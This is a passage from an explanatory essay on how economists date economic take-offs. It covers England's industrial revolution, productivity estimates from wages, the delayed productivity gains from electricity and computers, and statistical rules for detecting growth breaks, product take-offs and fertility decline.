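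David Greasley and Les Oxley had earlier proposed a criterion based on how long shocks to industrial output lasted, rather than on the speed of growth. In most periods, they argued, output returned to its old path after a good or bad year. During the industrial revolution, which they dated from 1780 to 1851, each such shock shifted the path itself. Crafts and Mills reproduced this result for industrial output when they assumed a straight trend, but it disappeared when they allowed the trend to curve, and the period again stood out for its speed of growth.

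The curved trends also give dates for the end of the acceleration. Growth in industrial output peaked at 2.99% a year in 1842, and growth in total output at 2.27% in 1857. Rostow's date for British maturity, 1850, falls between the two, although he chose it because of the technology on display at the Great Exhibition of 1851. Measured by growth, the industrial revolution began and ended within about 75 years, whereas Rostow's technological criterion has the economy moving on to the next stage.

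### Reading productivity from wages

Output estimates for the Middle Ages rest on many assumptions about what people grew, made and ate. In *When Did Growth Begin*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) tried to avoid these assumptions by using mainly wages and population to estimate when *productivity* began to grow. Productivity is how much an economy can produce with given amounts of land, labour and capital. They consider the wage and population series among the best measured of those that go back so far.

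The method relies on the fact that England's land was fixed. When the population grew, people farmed worse land, or crowded more workers onto the same fields, and an extra worker added less than the one before. If employers pay workers what the last one adds, wages fall as population rises. The line that relates the two is the labour demand curve. In its simplest form it is

w = φ + a − αl

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, l of the number of workers and a of productivity, φ is a constant, and α measures how steeply wages fall as workers become more numerous. A change in population moves the economy along the curve. A rise in productivity shifts the whole curve upwards, so that employers pay more for the same number of workers. Once α is known, subtraction gives a for every decade.

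Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α from the Black Death, which cut the number of workers for reasons unrelated to wages or technology. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because landlords had obtained a law in 1351 that capped wages at their old level and may have worked for a few years. The comparison gives an α of 0.70, so halving the number of workers raises the real wage by about 62%.

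Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose, then fell again as the population recovered between 1450 and 1600. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. Later in the seventeenth century population and wages rose together, so productivity must have grown.

Real wages alone would have given the wrong date for the take-off. They rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, long enough to satisfy almost any rule requiring growth to persist, and then lost most of that gain. They fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity was growing. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this pause in wage growth to rapid population growth, whereas Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for the poor wages of the early industrial period.

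To date the shift, they allowed average productivity growth to change once between 1550 and 1800, and calculated the probability that the shift came in each decade. The probability is highest for the decade that began in 1600, stays high for the next two, and then falls. In the simple model, there is a 59% chance that the shift came before 1640 and a 73% chance that it came before 1680. The headline date of 1600 is the most likely decade in a fairly wide range, and they acknowledge that they use it "for expositional simplicity". The probability of 1600 is higher in their fuller models.

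They set the second break at 1810 in advance, to represent the industrial revolution, rather than estimating it from their data. The date is therefore not further evidence of when the industrial revolution began.

### Why the break of 1810 shrinks

How sharp that second break looks depends on the model. Average productivity growth per decade comes out as follows in three versions:

| Model | Before 1600 | From 1600 | From 1810 |
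|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and a falling role for land | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Accounting for capital has a modest effect on the estimates, because some of the rise in wages came from more tools and buildings, which leaves less to attribute to productivity. Accounting for the falling role of land has a very large effect.

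Before steam power, most energy came from the land, as food for people, fodder for animals or firewood. Coal removed the limit that land had placed on the energy supply. England and Wales used about eleven times as much energy in 1850 as in 1700, and coal supplied 92% of it. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, the weight of land in production falls from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. They infer this from rents, which rose only modestly after 1760. If land had stayed as important as before, the enormous growth of labour and capital should have made it very scarce and expensive.

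The weight of land matters because the population was growing so fast. If the population doubled while real wages and the return on capital stayed the same, their equations imply that productivity rose by about 45% with a land weight of 0.54, but by only about 22% with a weight of 0.29. When land has a lower weight, population growth reduces wages less, so it takes less productivity growth to explain why wages rose after 1800.

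The acceleration from 2% to 5% understates the importance of the industrial revolution because it leaves out the most important change, the freeing of production from the land. Most people would call the steam engine an improvement in technology, but the third model classifies this effect of it as "structural change". Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that the label depends on how detailed a model one uses. The growth in output is the same under all three models.

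Land plays an even larger part in their account of wages. In an economy limited by land, higher wages make the population grow, and the larger population pushes wages down again. Steady productivity growth can raise wages for centuries, but only up to a ceiling that depends on the rate of productivity growth divided by the product of land's weight and the response of population to income. With the baseline estimates for England before 1760, productivity growth of 2% a decade puts the ceiling at about three and a half times the wage level under stagnation, though the response of population is so poorly measured that the multiple could be very different. So productivity growth from 1600 did not by itself guarantee that incomes would go on rising. Land also had to stop limiting the economy, which makes a good case for keeping the industrial revolution as the take-off even if growth started earlier.

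Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch golden age all had long periods of growth that later faded, and an observer in England in 1750 could not have ruled out that England's growth would fade too.

Another weakness is the model's assumption that land did not begin to lose importance before 1760. This date was chosen partly because it is a traditional start for the industrial revolution and partly because the capital figures begin then. But in the energy figures that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, up from about a tenth in 1560. By Smil's 25% threshold, coal had therefore arrived before 1700. Much of it heated homes rather than driving machines, so its effect on production may have been small. Still, some of what the model counts as productivity growth between 1600 and 1760 could be production already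 becoming less dependent on land.

Most of the checks they ran still put the start of productivity growth at 1600. Other wage series give similar results, and so does another population series for the years before 1540. People may have worked more days a year after 1600, and allowing for that raises productivity growth to 3% a decade before 1800 and 6% afterwards, without changing when it began. The strongest support comes from outside the model, in a 2018 finding by Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi that the share of English workers in farming held steady through the sixteenth century and began its long fall around 1600.

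Bouscasse and colleagues estimate zero productivity growth before 1600, but they cannot exclude very slow growth. Michael Kremer argued from world population figures that slow growth goes back hundreds of thousands of years, and his figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is too low for their estimate to rule out. If any growth above zero counts as a beginning, English data from 1250 onwards cover too short a period to find it.

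### Clark's long stagnation

Gregory Clark, whose wage series Bouscasse and colleagues use, estimated that English productivity was no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. He measured productivity from incomes rather than output, as a weighted average of changes in real wages, land rents and the return on capital. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500, and Robert Allen estimates the rise for farming alone at 162%.

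The two series use much of the same raw data, so most of the gap must come from method. Part of it came from an error in Clark's 2010 series, since corrected by Clark, that made measured productivity drop by about 22% between the 1540s and the 1550s. Another part comes from the weights given to land, labour and capital. Bouscasse and colleagues average the weights at the start and end of each decade, which matters a good deal before 1600, when wages and rents were moving in opposite directions. They also infer different weights and different prices for land and capital.

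Clark commented that the swings in his series, unless they are measurement error, imply "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the economy's performance before industrialisation. That is a good reason to prefer the newer series, whose swings are smaller, and Allen's figures for farming also support that choice. But the newer series depends on the assumption that wages reflected what a worker added to output. If medieval employers held wages below that level and the labour market slowly became freer, the change would appear in the model as rising productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues think the bias is small because the process was slow, but they are looking for growth of only 2% a decade, so even a slow process could matter more than they allow.

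According to Crafts and Mills, Clark sees slow growth in output per person from about 1600 and rejects only the idea of a long rise from 1300 to 1800 driven by trade and specialisation. His data therefore also support two dates for the take-off. Growth resumed around 1600, but productivity did not clearly pass its fifteenth-century peak until after 1850. A historian who counts growth as a take-off only once it passes the earlier peak will choose the later date.

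### Could the Glorious Revolution have started it?

In 1688 opponents of James II drove him from the throne, and the regime that followed shared power between Crown, Parliament and the courts. In 1989 Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that this settlement made property secure and so laid the foundation for economic growth. If growth had already begun, the settlement cannot have started it. The proposed dates fall on both sides:

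| Date | Indicator | Criterion | Could 1688 have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1476 | Total output | First lasting growth after the Black Death (Crafts and Mills) | No |
| 1582 | Output, extended to 2011 | First of two fitted breaks (Greasley, Madsen and Wohar) | No |
| About 1600 | Productivity | Most probable break in average growth (Bouscasse and colleagues) | No |
| 1663 | Output per person | First rise in trend growth (Crafts and Mills) | No |
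| 1781 | Total and industrial output | Trend growth rises above 2% a year (Crafts and Mills) | Yes |
| 1783 | Investment, leading industries and institutions | Growth becomes self-sustaining (Rostow) | Yes |
| 1822 | Output per person | Trend growth reaches about 1% a year (Crafts and Mills) | Yes |
| After 1850 | Productivity | Passes its fifteenth-century level (Clark) | Yes |

Rostow listed the settlement of 1688 among the reasons Britain was the first country to take off. This is consistent with his date of 1783 for the start of the take-off, because he treated the settlement as a precondition rather than the sharp stimulus that sets one off. An event 95 years earlier is unlikely to have been such a stimulus.

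Bouscasse and colleagues reject the Glorious Revolution of 1688 as the origin of growth because, by their simple estimate, productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680. They instead suggest the Reformation and Henry VIII's seizure of the monasteries' land, printing and the spread of literacy, and the growth of overseas trade as possible causes. Their evidence against 1688 is good but not overwhelming. The same simple model gives a 27% chance that the break came in 1680 or later, and Crafts and Mills chose their date of 1663, only 25 years before the revolution, by looking at a graph.

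There is little sign that growth picked up soon after the revolution, as it should have if the revolution had a large and rapid effect. In the simple model, productivity grew by 4.2% a decade from 1640 to 1680 and by 4.5% a decade from 1680 to 1810. In the output data, growth per person slowed from 0.84% a year before 1707 to 0.27% afterwards. The settlement that followed the revolution may still have mattered by sustaining growth. Dan Bogart and Gary Richardson stress the many acts by which later Parliaments reorganised rights to land. Without these acts, England's growth might have faded, as earlier booms had elsewhere, and knowing when growth began cannot rule that out.

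The early dates also allow the reverse, that growth helped to cause the Glorious Revolution. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that Atlantic trade enriched a class of merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and won them through the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. Marx had similarly argued that a new class of capitalist farmers and manufacturers broke the political order that stood in its way. Dating growth from 1783 doesn't rule out these accounts, because merchants could have grown rich from trade long before the economy as a whole took off.

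## When did electricity and computers arrive?

Electricity's arrival in the United States can be dated to its invention in 1879, its first sale to the public in 1882, the start of its spread in 1894, the point when it overtook steam in factories in about 1918, or its effect on productivity in the 1920s. The range for computers is about as wide, from the 1940s to the 1990s. Historians know the events and quantities much better for both technologies than for medieval England, so more data would not narrow either range by much.

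Thomas Edison produced a practical electric lamp in 1879. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, his Pearl Street Station in New York became the country's first commercial central power station on 4 September 1882. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, thinks electric motors first drove factory machinery in 1883. But by the end of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and motors supplied about 5% of the power driving factory machinery. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, estimated that these shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

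Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), collected figures that allow a comparison of the spread of motors with productivity in American factories:

| Year | Electric motors' share of horsepower | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 4.8% | 146 | 70 |
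| 1909 | 24.7% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors spread fastest between 1909 and 1919, but output per hour grew by only about 1.1% a year in that decade, compared with 5.6% a year in the next. Output per unit of capital halved over the forty years to 1919, then rose by 50% over the following ten years.

*Total factor productivity* (output relative to capital and labour combined) followed the same pattern. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that in American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. An economist who dates electricity's arrival by its effect on productivity would therefore choose the 1920s, forty years after Edison's lamp.

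### The 1% rule

A general purpose technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and makes further inventions easier. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) wanted an objective way to date the eras of electricity and information technology, which they consider perhaps the two most important such technologies so far. They start each era when the technology reaches 1% adoption in the median sector and end it when the adoption curve flattens.

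One study dates the arrival of electricity and computers to the year each reached a 1% share in the median industry or sector. For electricity, it uses the share of each industry's horsepower that came from electric motors, across 15 manufacturing industries. A straight line between the median shares for the 1890 and 1900 censuses crosses 1% in 1894. For computers, it uses computer equipment and software as a share of each sector's capital, across 62 sectors. The median share reaches 1% in 1971. The electricity curve flattens in about 1929, while the computer curve was still rising when the study was written.

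The median is a sensible choice because it reaches 1% only when half of the industries have done so, which fits the idea of a technology that spreads everywhere. A national total could have passed 1% because of heavy use in just a few trades. In 1889, printers and publishers owned over a quarter of all the motor capacity in factories.

The choice of 1% is harder to defend, and Jovanovic and Rousseau leave open whether it is the right level. They also use it for computers so that both eras have a common standard. In Devine's totals for all factories, electricity's share passes 1% in the early 1890s, 10% in about 1902, 25% in 1909 and 50% in about 1918. Raising the threshold from 1% to 10% moves the date of electricity's arrival about a decade later.

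The 1894 date for the median industry is also less precise than it looks, because it is interpolated along a straight line between two censuses ten years apart. Growth in the early part of an S-curve is closer to a constant percentage. In Devine's totals, assuming constant percentage growth instead of a straight line moves the 1% date about three years later. If the median industry stood at 0.1% in 1890, the same correction would move its date from 1894 to about 1897, so "the mid-1890s" would be a fair description of the result.

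Jovanovic and Rousseau had already suggested both dates on other grounds. By their account, the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up in 1894, and Intel invented the first microprocessor, the 4004, in 1971. Neither event can have caused the 1% share that coincides with it, although the agreement seems to support the rule, especially for computers, since they had chosen 1% by looking at electricity. Devine dates the power from Niagara to 1895, a year after the median industry is supposed to have reached 1%. The computers that businesses owned in 1971 were mainframes and minicomputers built without microprocessors, so the 1% share in that year reflects the spread of older machines, and its match with Intel's chip looks like a coincidence.

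A more serious problem is that 1% marks a different stage of adoption for each technology. Electric motors could supply nearly all of a factory's horsepower, and by 1939 they supplied 86%. Computers can never make up nearly all of a firm's capital, because the firm also needs buildings, vehicles and other machines. If computers level off at 10%, the median sector was already a tenth of the way to its ceiling in 1971, whereas electricity in 1894 was only about a hundredth of the way. On a logistic curve with a turnover time of 30 years, computers would have passed 1% of their ceiling around 1955, 16 years earlier.

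Other indicators give later dates. David and Wright cite estimates by the economists Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh of the services that American businesses got from their equipment each year. Computers provided only 0.56% of these services in 1979, so by this measure they reached 1% after that year. The 1% threshold can therefore date the arrival of computers to the 1950s, 1971 or about 1980, depending on the denominator and the ceiling.

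Jovanovic and Rousseau say that their dates would change little if they used adoption by households instead of firms. This is plausible for electricity, since 3% of homes had electric light at the end of the nineteenth century. It cannot be right for personal computers, because hardly any household could have owned one in 1971, and their own ownership figures begin in 1975. This affects their finding that households adopted the personal computer about as fast as electricity, which they measure from 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers. They are puzzled that the computer did not spread faster, given how quickly its price fell. If the count starts when people could buy one, it did spread faster than electricity, which resolves much of the puzzle.

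Their end date for electricity has a different weakness, which is that electricity kept spreading afterwards. Electric motors' share of factory power rose by another eight percentage points between 1929 and 1939, and the spread to homes paused in 1929 but resumed a few years later. Nearly 70% of households had a connection in 1929, and the U.S. Census Bureau found electric light in 78.7% of occupied homes in 1940. A rule that required 90% of homes would date completion to after 1940. The Great Depression, which began in 1929, may have interrupted the spread, so the curve could have flattened as much because money was short as because few new customers remained.

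### Why the gains came late

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine describes a network that turned from morning to night, no matter how few machines were in use. If a shaft or the engine broke, work stopped throughout the room or even the factory.

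The first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms in 1895. Next, owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own short shaft and motor. In the last stage, called *unit drive*, every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared.

Most of the gain came with unit drive. David and Wright explain that factories no longer needed walls strong enough to hold up heavy shafts, so firms could build lighter, single-storey plants. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, which moved materials through the plant faster, and alter one department without stopping the others. These changes saved capital as well as labour, which helps explain why output per unit of capital began to rise after 1919.

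Few firms could switch quickly to unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor. Steam-age factories that still worked were worth keeping, and cheap power from large regional utilities became widely available only after about 1914. It took the investment boom of the 1920s for firms to build many new plants around unit drive.

Some of the lag between electrification and productivity growth comes from how economists measure electrification. Horsepower figures count a motor that turned an old line shaft the same as motors of equal total power mounted on individual machines, though only individual motors (unit drive) allowed the new factory layout. If economists dated electrification by the share of machines with their own motors, its spread would come later and its effect on productivity would seem much faster.

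David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation of the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50% to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept their workers longer. Henry Ford's assembly methods were also spreading. The dates 1919 to 1929 therefore mark the combined effect of electrification and these other changes, and it is hard to tell how large the surge would have been with electricity alone.

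There is nonetheless good evidence that electricity mattered. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause, and output per unit of capital rose most where electrification had gone furthest. Britain and Japan also had faster growth in manufacturing productivity as their factories electrified, despite very different economies:

| Country | Before | Surge | After |
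|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% a year (1909–1919) | 5.3% (1919–1929) | just under 2% (1929–1937) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–1920) | 4.3% (1920–1930) | 2.2% (1930–1938) |
| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–1937) | |

Britain's productivity surge was stronger after 1929 than before. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories had caught up with America's in their use of electric power. Electricity therefore arrived in Britain largely in the 1930s, judged by its effect on productivity, and the American date does not apply there.

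The American surge would also fail a persistence rule that required 5% growth for twenty years. David and Wright still regard it as the start of a high-growth era that lasted into the 1970s. That is reasonable, since growth after 1929, though slower, was still well above its pre-1919 rate. But it means they are judging the surge by what came later.

### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 Robert Solow, who had questioned Rostow at Konstanz, remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This became known as the *Solow paradox*. The newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* presents David's 1990 paper as an attempt to explain it by analogy with electricity. David noted that 1900 was as long after Edison's lamp and the first power stations as 1990 was after Intel's memory chip of 1969 and its microprocessor, which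 he dated to 1970. Electricity had barely affected productivity by 1900, so it was too early to be disappointed in computers.

This argument depends on when the computer age is taken to begin. People were using mainframes well before the microprocessor, and in 1952 they used them to predict correctly the result of the American presidential election. Counting from 1952, the computer age was 38 years old in 1990. By 1920, 38 years after Pearl Street opened, the surge had begun. An early start date therefore makes the missing gains of 1990 look slightly late and weakens David's case for patience.

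The number of computers in use supported his argument better. By David and Wright's comparison, the American economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as its factories had been electrified at the start of the twentieth century. A technology used so little cannot raise or lower national productivity much.

They also explain why the computers that firms did buy made so little difference. In the 1970s many offices had machines designed for one task, such as word processing. In the 1980s firms replaced them with personal computers, which were more flexible but did little to change how work was organised. Many were used mainly as terminals for the company mainframe, which took only a small part of their power. As in the first electric factories, the new machines were added to an old system. David and Wright expected larger gains from networks, the internet and specialised devices such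 as supermarket scanners, because these would push firms to reorganise.

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a hundred workers make 100 units a year, then ten of them spend a year redesigning the plant. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians count the ten workers' hours but don't count the new design as output. If the new layout lets the hundred workers make 103 units a year, measured productivity rises by 14% from its low point. Some of that rise is the return on work that the statistics left out. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the *productivity J-curve*, because measured productivity falls below true productivity before rising above it. A date based on measured productivity will therefore tend to be too late, and the surge will look too steep.

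The dates make it difficult to attribute the whole slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s to such hidden investment. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, American productivity growth had begun to decline more than a decade before 1971, so computers cannot have started the decline if the computer era began in that year. They could have started it if the era began with mainframes, but only if firms invested heavily in reorganisation while computers were still rare. Jovanovic and Rousseau report that studies disagree about whether information technology caused even a large part of the slowdown.

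American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s. *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) compared six countries and found the fastest growth in the industries that made computers and communications equipment. In several countries outside the United States, the improvement may have been confined to these industries. By contrast, the productivity surge associated with electrification in the 1920s reached almost every branch of manufacturing. If the arrival of computers is dated by their effect on the firms that use them, the late 1990s may be too early for some countries.

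Differences in how statisticians treat quality also complicate the comparison. When a computer doubles in power at the same price, many statistical agencies use a *hedonic* price index to record the improvement as more output. Nobody did this for steam engines or electric motors. Edquist and Henrekson suggest that this could be one reason why computer makers show unusual productivity growth and the makers of those earlier machines do not.

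### Steam, and the limits of the comparison

Steam took much longer than electricity or computers to raise productivity growth. Edquist and Henrekson count about 140 years from the original steam engine to a substantial rise, or 90 if James Watt's improved engine counts as the invention. They count 40 to 50 years for both electricity and computers. The figure for computers implies a start before the mid-1960s, since forty years from 1971 had not yet passed when they wrote.

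Nicholas Crafts reached a similar view of steam through *growth accounting*, which estimates how much each input adds to growth. He found that steam contributed very little to British productivity growth before 1830 and contributed most after 1850, some eighty years after Watt's 1769 patent. By then, better engines had made steam power cheap enough to spread well beyond mines and textile mills. Steam can therefore explain little of the faster growth in total output that Crafts and Mills date to 1781, even though Watt's engine was already on sale.

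Critics of David's analogy object that computers improved too fast for electricity to be a useful guide. By Jovanovic and Rousseau's figures, the price of electricity relative to other prices fell by a factor of about ten over the twentieth century, while that of computing fell by a factor of about 10,000 in four decades. A later technology that improves even faster might not need forty years, or might not follow any earlier pattern.

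David and Wright reply that computers improved faster than electric motors but did not spread faster. Between 1899 and 1914, the motors that drove machines inside factories spread at almost exactly the same rate as computers later increased their share of the services from business equipment. This is a fair answer to the claim that electricity and computers cannot be compared. It also fits their explanation of the lag, because firms still have to redesign their factories and offices when machines become cheaper.

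They warn that two similar growth rates may be a coincidence, and that the history of the dynamo cannot be used to predict that a surge from computers must come, when it will come or what shape it will have. David had made a related point in *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), where he described such transitions as contingent on the path each one takes. Economists who look for AI's effects in American productivity figures for 2025 and 2026 can use his explanation of why gains may be late, but they have no good reason to assume the same forty-year delay.

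The comparison also rests on very few cases, which economists chose with hindsight. Edquist and Henrekson complain that the usual definition of a general purpose technology identifies the important ones only after the fact, and they doubt that any general pattern will repeat closely. A technology that reached 1% of the median sector and then stalled would meet Jovanovic and Rousseau's onset criterion, but historians of technological revolutions would probably leave it out.

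## Which rules find a take-off in data, and how soon can they do so?

Economists singled out electricity and computers as great technologies after seeing their effects. To rely less on hindsight, a researcher can fix a rule in advance, apply it to every series and accept the dates it gives. Economists, marketing researchers and demographers have all developed such rules. Most of these rules need years of later data to date a take-off, so they are more useful to historians than to people who want to know whether one is happening now.

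### Breaks in a trend

The standard method for finding structural breaks comes from Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, who worked out the statistical theory for series with several breaks at unknown dates. Applied to output y, the model for the stretch of years between one break and the next is

ln y(t) = a + bt + error

where b is the growth rate, and both a and b can change at each break. For any placement of the breaks, the analyst fits a separate line to each stretch, squares the gaps between the lines and the data, and adds up the squares. The estimated break dates are those that make this total smallest. In a century of yearly data there are about 157,000 ways to place three breaks, but a program only has to fit a line to each of the 5,000 or so possible stretches once and then find the best combination.

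Adding a break never makes the fit worse, so an analyst can't choose the number of breaks by looking for the smallest total error. EViews' *User's Guide*, the manual of a statistics program, explains that an analyst who doesn't know the number sets a maximum and then tests. The analyst keeps an extra break only if it reduces the error by more than chance plausibly would. The test has to be strict because the analyst has searched for the best date, and at least one of a hundred candidate dates will usually fit quite well by luck. For a change in a single coefficient, the usual cut-off is more than twice as high for a date found by searching as for one chosen in advance.

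A break need not be a take-off, since growth may slow down or soon change again. *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) describes an algorithm by Jones and Olken that allows any number of breaks at any spacing. The algorithm finds three breaks in Uganda within five years, while the paper's own rule finds one acceleration, in 1989. At most one of the three breaks can have started a long period of steady growth, so a researcher looking for take-offs has to add a persistence rule.

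Break tests also assume that trends change suddenly. Suppose growth rises by a tenth of a percentage point every year for forty years, from 1% to 5%. This series has no break, but several straight lines fit it better than one, so a break test will still report dates if the data are good enough. Those dates only mark where straight lines best approximate a curve. A smooth trend, like the one Crafts and Mills tried for Britain, suits such a series better, but it gives no starting date until somebody chooses a threshold.

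The method is also slow, because it needs data on both sides of a break. Analysts commonly require each stretch to contain at least 15% of the observations. With sixty years of data, they cannot place a break in the last nine years.

### Filters for growth accelerations

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik wanted accelerations large enough to matter for people's incomes, so they set cut-offs for size. They measure growth in output per person over eight years, t to t+7, by fitting a straight line to its logarithm. An acceleration can start in year t if it meets all of these conditions:

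- growth from t to t+7 is at least 3.5% a year;
- this is at least 2 percentage points faster than growth from t−7 to t;
- output per person in year t+7 is at least as high as in any year up to t.

The last condition excludes countries that are only recovering from a slump. When several consecutive years qualify, Hausmann and colleagues choose the one where a break in the trend fits best, so the filter includes a small break test.

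"Growth Accelerations", by Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, covers 110 countries and identifies 83 accelerations in 60 of them that began between 1957 and 1992. A typical country had about a 25% chance of starting one in any given decade. The list includes South Korea in 1962 and China in 1978, but also Britain in 1982, when growth rose from 1.1% to 3.5% a year, which is not usually considered a take-off. Britain's industrial revolution would not qualify, because on Crafts and Mills' estimates output per person grew by only about 1% a year after 1822, less than a third of the required 3.5%. Cut-offs that suit poor countries catching up in the twentieth century are therefore a bad way to date the take-off of the first country to industrialise.

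Hausmann and colleagues call their cut-offs "defensible, but admittedly arbitrary", and they report how the count changes with each of them:

| Part of the rule | Looser version | Rule as used | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth afterwards | 3.0%: 90 episodes | 3.5%: 83 | 4.0%: 68 |
| Increase in growth | 1.5 points: 93 | 2.0 points: 83 | 2.5 points: 67 |
| Length of the periods compared | 5 years: 125 | 8 years: 83 | 10 years: 37 |

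The length of the periods matters most. Requiring periods of ten years instead of eight cuts the number of accelerations found by more than half.

The filter can also miss gradual change. SUERF's *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations* gives the example of India, which has grown impressively since the early 1990s but has had no acceleration by this rule, because growth never rose by two points and stayed there for eight years. The midpoints of the two periods that the filter compares are seven years apart, so when growth rises steadily, the measured increase is seven times the yearly rise. A steady rise must therefore be almost 0.3 points a year to pass. If a country's growth rose by 0.1 points a year for forty years, it would end up growing four points faster, but the filter would find no acceleration.

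The source of the data also changes the dates. Hausmann and colleagues used the Penn World Tables, a set of national income estimates, then repeated the exercise with World Bank figures. Of the 56 accelerations they could check, 25 kept the same starting year, 15 moved by one or two years, and six moved by more. South Korea's moved from 1962 to 1967 and China's from 1978 to 1981. The other ten disappeared, including Haiti's, the largest on the list. Haiti's growth after 1990 was 12.7% a year in the Penn figures and minus 5% in the World Bank's. Hausmann and colleagues find the overall agreement encouraging, and it probably is for counting accelerations, but the five-year shift in Korea's date is more of a problem for a historian who wants to know which reform came just before its take-off.

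They argue, reasonably, against relying on statistical significance, because two countries could have identical accelerations and only the one with steadier output would pass the test. But volatility matters if the question is whether the trend really changed. Suppose growth varies randomly around its trend by 5 points a year. The difference between two seven-year averages then has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 2.7 points, so a measured increase of 2 points could easily be luck. With yearly noise of 1.5 points, the standard error is only 0.8, and the same increase would be fairly convincing. They find that nearly all of the 83 accelerations are significant, partly because most are much larger than 2 points.

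Many accelerations faded after their eight years of fast growth. Hausmann and colleagues could measure growth over roughly the following decade for 69 of them. It was negative in 16 cases, between 0 and 2% in another 16, and at least 2%, about the long-run average of the rich countries, in only 37. Ghana, for example, grew by 8.3% a year after 1965 and then shrank. If a take-off means lasting growth, nearly half of these accelerations were false starts, although all of them met a persistence rule that many forecasters would consider strict.

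### When a new product takes off

Sales of a new product often jump so sharply that a year or two of data is enough to identify the take-off. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) found that sales of new kinds of household durables rose by more than 400% on average at take-off. Most marketing textbooks showed sales growing along a smooth curve, and the managers Golder and Tellis spoke to tended to forecast growth in a straight line.

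A fixed percentage of sales growth would be a poor threshold for take-off. A product that goes from 1,000 units to 4,000 has grown by 300% but may still have few buyers, whereas one that goes from 200,000 to 400,000 has only doubled but may well be taking off. Golder and Tellis therefore let the required growth depend on the level of sales already reached, using the same schedule for every kind of product. Take-off is the first year in which growth exceeds the requirement for that level. They report that the rule identified the take-off correctly in over 90% of their product categories. "Correctly" must mean that the rule agreed with some other judgement of when take-off came, so it cannot replace that judgement.

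In 16 product categories launched after the Second World War, take-off came an average of six years after launch, compared with 18 years for categories launched before the war. At take-off in the post-war categories, an average of 1.7% of potential buyers owned the product, and its price had fallen to 63% of the launch price. That level of ownership lies between the 1% that Jovanovic and Rousseau used for electricity and the 2.5% that Bento and Wilson used for energy technologies. Because the methods differ so much, their agreement is some reason to look for the onset of adoption at 1% or 2%.

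Golder and Tellis also tried to predict take-offs with a *hazard model*, which estimates the chance that a product will take off in a given year if it has not already done so. Price and market penetration were strongly associated with that chance. The expected error was 1.9 years for a prediction made at launch and 1.2 years for one made a year ahead. The average wait for take-off was six years, so these predictions are useful but not precise.

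An average calculated only from products that took off can't show a manager whether a new product will take off at all. Many products are withdrawn first, and their firms never learn whether they would have taken off later. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Great New Products Fail* cites a study of almost 9,000 new products that a national retailer had stocked widely, of which only 40% were still on sale three years later. Most of these were presumably ordinary new goods rather than the first of their kind, so the figure does not give the failure rate for Golder and Tellis's categories, but it shows how many cases a list of successes can leave out.

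### The 10% fall in births

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, couples across Europe began to have far fewer children. The Princeton European Fertility Project, which the demographer Ansley Coale led in the 1960s and 1970s, dated the start of this decline province by province. Brown and Guinnane (2003) describe its dating method in *Two Statistical Problems in the Princeton Project on the European Fertility Transition*.

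The project's main indicator was an index of marital fertility, I_g. It divides the births to married women in a province by the births they would have had at the rates of the Hutterites, a North American religious group with very large families. The index has to leave out changes in marriage, because fewer births might only mean fewer wives. The project calculated overall fertility as

I_f = I_m × I_g + (1 − I_m) × I_h

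where I_m measures how many women are married and I_h is the fertility of unmarried women. If I_g is 0.72, I_h is 0.02 and I_m falls from 0.50 to 0.45, overall fertility falls by more than 9%, although no married couple has changed its behaviour.

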